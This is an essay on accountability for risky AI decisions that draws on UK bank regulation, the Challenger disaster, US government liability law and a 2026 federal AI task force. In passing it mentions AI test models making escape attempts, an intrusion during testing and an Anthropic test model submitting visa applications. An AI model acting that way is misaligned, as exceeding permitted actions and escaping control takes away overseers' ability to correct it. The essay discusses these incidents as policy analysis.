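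Companies can also satisfy a process standard on paper. TSB had a grid of questions for each department to answer, and its outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. The directors received 972 pages, but not the letter setting out what SABIS had promised. A reviewer who checked only that every box was filled in would have missed the omission, so it matters that Lerner and Tetlock's audience was well informed.

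### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies could assign responsibility in advance, as banks do, without waiting for a law. OpenAI could name one person who may turn off a monitor and one who may restart a test after an intrusion, and give both the authority to refuse. This would take little effort. It would have made the events of July 2026 much easier to investigate, and it might have made someone think harder before restarting the test.

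Fines would work less well on AI company leaders than on bankers. British regulators start from a manager's income when they set a fine, and 15 per cent of Sam Altman's reported salary would be about $11,400, which is trivial beside his investments. The New England bankers' families could lose much of what they owned, but few plausible fines would take as large a share from the founders of leading AI companies. Basing fines on total wealth would help, but it would not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a catastrophe could cause more damage than even these founders could pay for.

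The power to approve managers looks more promising. Losing the right to run the company would hurt a rich founder much more than a fine, and no insurer can give the job back. A regulator with this power could even remove a founder whom the shareholders cannot. The power can also have an effect without formal rejections. In the year to September 2020, firms withdrew 98 applications for senior posts, and the Prudential Regulation Authority had never formally rejected a candidate. Some of those withdrawals may in effect have been refusals. Insurance also cannot cover a prison sentence, which the Hawley-Murphy bill might make possible in some cases.

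British regulators can insist on approving bank managers because banks need permission to operate. American AI developers need no such permission, so a government that wanted to approve their leaders would first have to create a licence, or forbid companies above a certain size to employ unapproved leaders. It would also need officials who could tell whether an AI executive is careful or only speaks well. Bank regulators could learn what imprudence looks like from centuries of bank failures, but AI regulators would start with only a handful of failures to study.

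Competition may be the hardest problem to solve. Suppose fear of a rival's head start raises the blame for delay in the model from $2 million to $8 million. The chief executive would then gain $12 million by releasing, which is more than the $10 million expected loss from a $100 million penalty, even with certain attribution. British banks are better protected from this pressure because the regime also covers their domestic competitors and the British branches of foreign banks. A rule for American AI executives could similarly reduce the pressure from other American companies, but it would not cover a developer in China.

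## Challenger, 1986: how accountability differs when government takes the decision

If a government built advanced AI, or decided when companies could release it, officials would face many of the choices that company leaders face now, but no shareholder or board could dismiss those officials. The fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is one of the best-documented cases of a government agency going ahead after engineers had objected.

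### The engineers' objection

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections in Utah. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections. The joints flexed when a booster ignited, and the rings had to spring into the gap quickly enough to hold back the hot gas, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

On the evening of 27 January, with a hard frost forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained that the most soot had leaked past the first ring on the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

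George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the contractor's advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They had some reason to doubt the evidence, because a launch at 75 degrees had also let gas past a seal and the engineers could not say at what temperature a seal would fail.

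Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend a launch, without the engineers' support. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

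The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit. A joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds. All seven people aboard died.

Thiokol had better evidence than it presented. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at flights without damage. It found seal damage on all four flights with seals at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above.

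### What the top of NASA did not know

Jesse Moore, the head of NASA's spaceflight office, gave the final approval. Neither he nor Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme under him, knew about Thiokol's objection. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, had been on the call. Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, early the next morning, but nobody at Marshall told Moore or Aldrich. The Marshall managers reasoned that Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, so there was nothing left to report.

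The commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, called the launch decision "flawed" and thought it highly unlikely that Moore and his colleagues would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

Engineers first found a damaged seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight and more than four years before the conference call. In 1982 NASA classified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call on 27 January.

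OpenAI says some warnings before the Hugging Face breach also failed to reach the leaders who needed them. But in NASA's case, outsiders can name the people who did not pass on Thiokol's objection.

### What happened to the people involved

Hardy, Lucas and Mulloy all left NASA within six months. Moore, who had just become director of the Johnson Space Center in Texas, gave up that job in October. Prosecutors charged nobody. The commission did not recommend dismissing anyone by name, but it urged NASA to end Marshall's "management isolation", by changing personnel if necessary.

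The engineers who had rightly objected to the launch were treated badly at first. McDonald told the commission about Thiokol's objection at a closed hearing in February, before NASA's managers had volunteered it. Thiokol then demoted him, but reinstated him after the commission and members of Congress protested. He later led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly said colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

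Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without admitting fault. The families of four crew members settled for about $7.7 million, of which Thiokol paid 60 per cent and the government the rest. The widow of the pilot, Michael Smith, could not recover anything from the government because Smith was a Navy officer, and the Supreme Court has barred claims against the government over injuries that members of the armed forces suffer in the course of their service. Congress paid for a replacement shuttle.

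### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that engineers, including those who later objected, had repeatedly classified damage to the seals as an acceptable risk. When she began studying the records, she had expected to find something like the obvious explanation, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly risked seven lives, but she came to reject it.

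Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, studied it and decided the shuttle could tolerate it. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so they then accepted slightly worse damage. No single step looked reckless. By January 1986 Mulloy had heard many reports of damaged seals, all from flights that had landed safely.

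If Vaughan is right, NASA could replace Mulloy and still have the same problem, since his successor would inherit the same schedule, budget and habits. The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports her argument. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam damaged the wing and another seven people died. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the first accident.

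Vaughan's account is less convincing about the final night. Damaged seals had become routine, but Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. McDonald and Boisjoly both thought NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to show the launch was unsafe. Mulloy and Reinartz could also have told Aldrich about the argument without deciding who was right. Years of habit help explain why they thought the risk was ordinary, and make it unfair to blame them for the whole accident. But they were still responsible for not passing on the objection. Vaughan argued that accountability should also extend to senior officials and politicians who were not on the call but had set NASA's goals and cut its resources.

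### Government and companies on five points

| | US company | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the decision-maker | The board or a controlling owner | The president, for most political appointees; Congress or voters, for the president |
| How soon | The same day, if nobody blocks the board | The same day for an appointee; up to four years for a president, unless Congress acts |
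| What records outsiders can compel | Some company records if they are shareholders; evidence if they sue | Agency records on request, with large exceptions; evidence if they sue |
| Who pays damages | The company and its insurers, occasionally the leader | Taxpayers, and sometimes contractors |
| Main legal protection | The business judgment rule, against shareholders | The discretionary-function exception, against injured people |

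A president can dismiss an appointee as quickly as a board can dismiss a chief executive, but career officials such as Mulloy are usually entitled to notice and an appeal. The president is harder to remove than most chief executives, because the House has to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate has to convict. Presidents have to leave after two terms, though, while Elon Musk can run SpaceX for as long as he controls the votes.

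Government's formal rules make it look much more open than a private company. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. The Act doesn't apply to private companies. A presidential commission or a congressional committee can obtain far more than a FOIA request can. The Rogers Commission collected about 6,300 documents and published its findings within about four months, whereas OpenAI published only a summary of the review into Sam Altman's dismissal.

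In practice, the right to government records can be slow and weak. A researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked the Justice Department in November 2022 for a legal analysis of a proposed digital dollar. The department found the documents in 2024, refused to release them in 2025 and twice sought more time after he sued. The case has since been dismissed, as he recounts in Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026). He is hardly a neutral witness, but his request took four years and produced no documents.

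### The discretionary-function exception

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer, though without a jury or punitive damages. It excludes claims about a "discretionary function or duty", even if an official abused that discretion. Congress did not want judges to second-guess policy through injury lawsuits.

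Under the Supreme Court's two-step test for whether the exception applies, a court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a law, regulation or specific policy dictated what to do and the official did something else, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that can involve public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost. Someone injured by a government driver who runs a red light can sue, because the driver was not making policy.

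The leading case on the first step is *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby caught polio from a vaccine in 1979, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials had no discretion to license a vaccine without that data.

Suppose a federal laboratory had released the model whose testers reported trouble on Monday. If a binding rule barred release until the testers had explained every escape attempt, an injured customer could probably overcome the exception. If the rule required officials to "weigh safety and national competitiveness", the claim would probably fail. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to write vague rules, and victims need to know exactly what the rules were.

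The discretionary-function exception resembles the business judgment rule, since both rest partly on the idea that judges should not remake other people's difficult decisions. But the exception stops a customer injured by the Thursday release from suing the government, while the business judgment rule leaves that customer free to sue the company. The exception also does not require an informed decision, as the business judgment rule does, so it can apply even if the official never read the testers' report.

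Officials also have personal protection. Under a 1988 law, when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, the United States replaces the employee as defendant. Altman might be liable if a plaintiff proved that he personally overruled a safety team, but a federal official who did the same would normally drop out of the case. Officials can still be sued for violating clearly established constitutional rights, though courts have become reluctant to allow such claims. They can also be prosecuted. Presidents have full immunity from damages for official acts and, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, broad immunity from prosecution for them.

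Private contractors can share some of this protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the maker warned of dangers it knew about. An AI developer working for the military might try to use this defence, but behaviour that a model learned in training would be hard to compare with a specification.

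### What voters reward and punish

Defenders of government control can reply that voters hold officials to account when courts do not. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten tested whether this depends on how clear it is who is responsible. They compared changes in the governing parties' vote with growth, inflation and unemployment across 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies between 1969 and 1988. They separated countries where responsibility was clear from those where it was blurred, for instance because several parties governed together, the opposition controlled a second chamber or opposition politicians chaired committees.

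Economic results helped explain how governing parties did in elections where responsibility was clear, but much less where it was blurred. This supports the idea that attribution matters to voters as well as to courts. Other researchers reanalysed the question in 2000 and did not find the same pattern, which makes this well-known result less certain. The economy also affects nearly every voter before an election, whereas an official's decision about an AI model might have no visible effect for years.

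Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied something closer to AI safety in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared presidential election results with federal disaster spending in the same American counties over several elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million a year on preparation.

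The $15 figure is an average and depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of preparation from everything else that reduces damage. The voting result depends less on this, and research on Germany also shows that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods raised the main governing party's vote share by 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and that a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election.

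Delaying a dangerous model is a form of preparation. If the delay works, nobody sees the harm it prevented, while the patients, companies or generals who wanted the model can complain immediately. An official might win more votes by allowing the release and responding energetically to the accident.

### How politicians avoid blame

Kent Weaver, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than getting credit. Voters notice losses more than gains of the same size, so a policy that helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot can lose votes for the politician behind it. Weaver thought politicians would often give up a chance for credit to reduce the risk of blame.

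He described eight ways of doing this. Politicians can keep a difficult choice off the agenda, or redefine it so that nobody has to lose. They can spend money to protect whoever would be hurt, pass the decision to someone else, or find a scapegoat. They can join their opponents in supporting whatever has become popular, or persuade all sides to act together so that voters cannot single anyone out. They can bind themselves to an automatic rule and say they had no choice.

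Shifting responsibility to others is already common in AI policy. When Altman and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He was right that any company can slow down by itself. But company leaders say they cannot stop unless their rivals do, which only a government could arrange. If nobody slows down, the companies and the government can therefore blame each other.

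Rules that bind the government in advance are more promising for safety. If a law required a pause after an escape, the official in charge would not have to defend each pause to an impatient president. Such a law would also remove the discretion that protects the government from lawsuits, which is one reason officials might resist it.

### Would officials be more cautious with advanced AI?

Several proposals would have government lead the development of advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that no start-up could safely handle superintelligence, and that a government project would bring better security and an established chain of command.

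Others expect a state project to be more dangerous. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, argued in 2024 that merging the leading Western developers into one project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power and remove the checks that competing companies provide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals might sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI.

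The history of drug regulation offers some support for the claim that blame makes officials careful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and Congress then gave the agency stronger powers. FDA officials risk much less blame for delaying a good drug than for approving a bad one. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drugs the FDA approved, but that he could not find one about its failure to approve a drug.

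Unlike the FDA, which judges other people's products, NASA was running its own programme and wanted it to succeed. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same American environmental laws. The public ones broke the laws more often and were less likely to be penalised, even though in theory they answered to voters as well as regulators. A state AI project would probably have weaker incentives to be careful than these facilities, which were not secret and had no foreign rivals.

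Nuclear weapons testing came closer to those conditions. The United States exploded nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada during its arms race with the Soviet Union. Nearly 1,200 downwind residents and relatives later sued, claiming that fallout had caused cancer. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn and monitor residents, and awarded damages in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 under the discretionary-function exception. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly 40 years after the tests began.

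Secrecy can also protect officials more than the country. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Officials with good reason to keep weapons designs secret can also classify other information because it embarrasses them.

The model from the banking section can combine these effects. Suppose an official would gain $200,000 in career prospects from an early release and suffer blame equivalent to a $100,000 loss for a delay. Releasing early is then worth $300,000 to the official. It also carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, which would end a career worth $4 million if people attributed it to the official. The official therefore waits only if the chance of attribution is above 75 per cent. At 90 per cent, the expected loss from releasing is $360,000, so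 the official waits. If secrecy lowers the chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and the official releases. If rivalry instead raises the blame for delay to $300,000, the official releases even when attribution is certain.

Officials might therefore be more cautious than company leaders when they review somebody else's model in public and have little to gain from its success. I would not expect the same caution from officials running a secret project to beat China. The cases of NASA, the public utilities and the Nevada tests all support this, though the invented numbers do not prove it.

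### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The task force coordinates federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence, and does not build models. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. During his time as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, from 2017 to 2020, the agency brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

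His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that they adopted a charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day term. Counting from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027.

Clayton's task force has more authority to ask questions than to punish. Michael is designing a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and hacks, Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports Clayton as saying that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes the White House's account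 of the first meeting, which mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

The four leaders sounded tougher in a message to AI companies that week, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. That requirement would matter more than the warning, because a company that didn't report could be breaking the law.

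The Justice Department created its own task force to organise AI cases and act as the main contact with Clayton's. When asked, prosecutors should notify it before seeking charges in AI matters. That could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives political appointees in Washington an early chance to discourage a case. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memo emphasises foreign misuse, crime and fraud, and supports policies that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

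On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are the most concrete result so far. No account of the task force's first two months reports that it fined a company or stopped a release.

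Clayton's appointment makes responsibility clearer, since the public now has one named official to question if federal oversight fails. But Trump can dismiss him at any time and wants him to keep America ahead. Clayton seems to share that aim, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (also reported in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He could expect Trump to blame him if China overtook American developers but, for the reason Healy and Malhotra found, would probably get no credit for a cautious recommendation that prevented a disaster.

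Representative Lori Trahan criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. From January the Democrats will control the committees that can summon Clayton, so he may have to answer harder questions. By Powell and Whitten's reasoning, divided government could also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame, because Trump could accuse Congress of failing to pass a law and Democrats could accuse him of blocking one.

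### The government's unpublished review of AI models

A separate programme involves officials more directly in releases. In early August the administration introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before companies release them, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The public evidence does not fully support that claim, because the framework is officially voluntary, but a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

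The White House says some of the tests involve classified information, which is plausible for tests of hacking or weapons. Its spokesperson also defended keeping unclassified material from the public, saying that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, were withheld in full, including the seven-page framework itself.

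This secrecy matters for any lawsuits after a disaster. Suppose officials review a model, see a worrying test result and raise no objection. A victim suing the government would need to show that a binding rule required the officials to act differently, but could not tell whether such a rule existed without the text of the framework. The company would also have known about the danger, but it could argue that the government had examined the model. Each could use the other's involvement to reduce its share of the blame.

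A court has been more forceful about another programme that Michael oversees, Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons whose leaders include Musk. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO (2026), sued over it in November under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official panels with outside members to have a charter, balanced membership and, with some exceptions, open meetings and records. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the panel's work "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its messages and drafts, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She had not yet decided whether the panel broke the law.

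The same Act might apply to Clayton's task force, which lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so a court would have to decide whether Sacks and Rice count as members or only give advice. If they are members, the public could ask to see the records of the task force, which decides how to respond when an AI company reports an escape.
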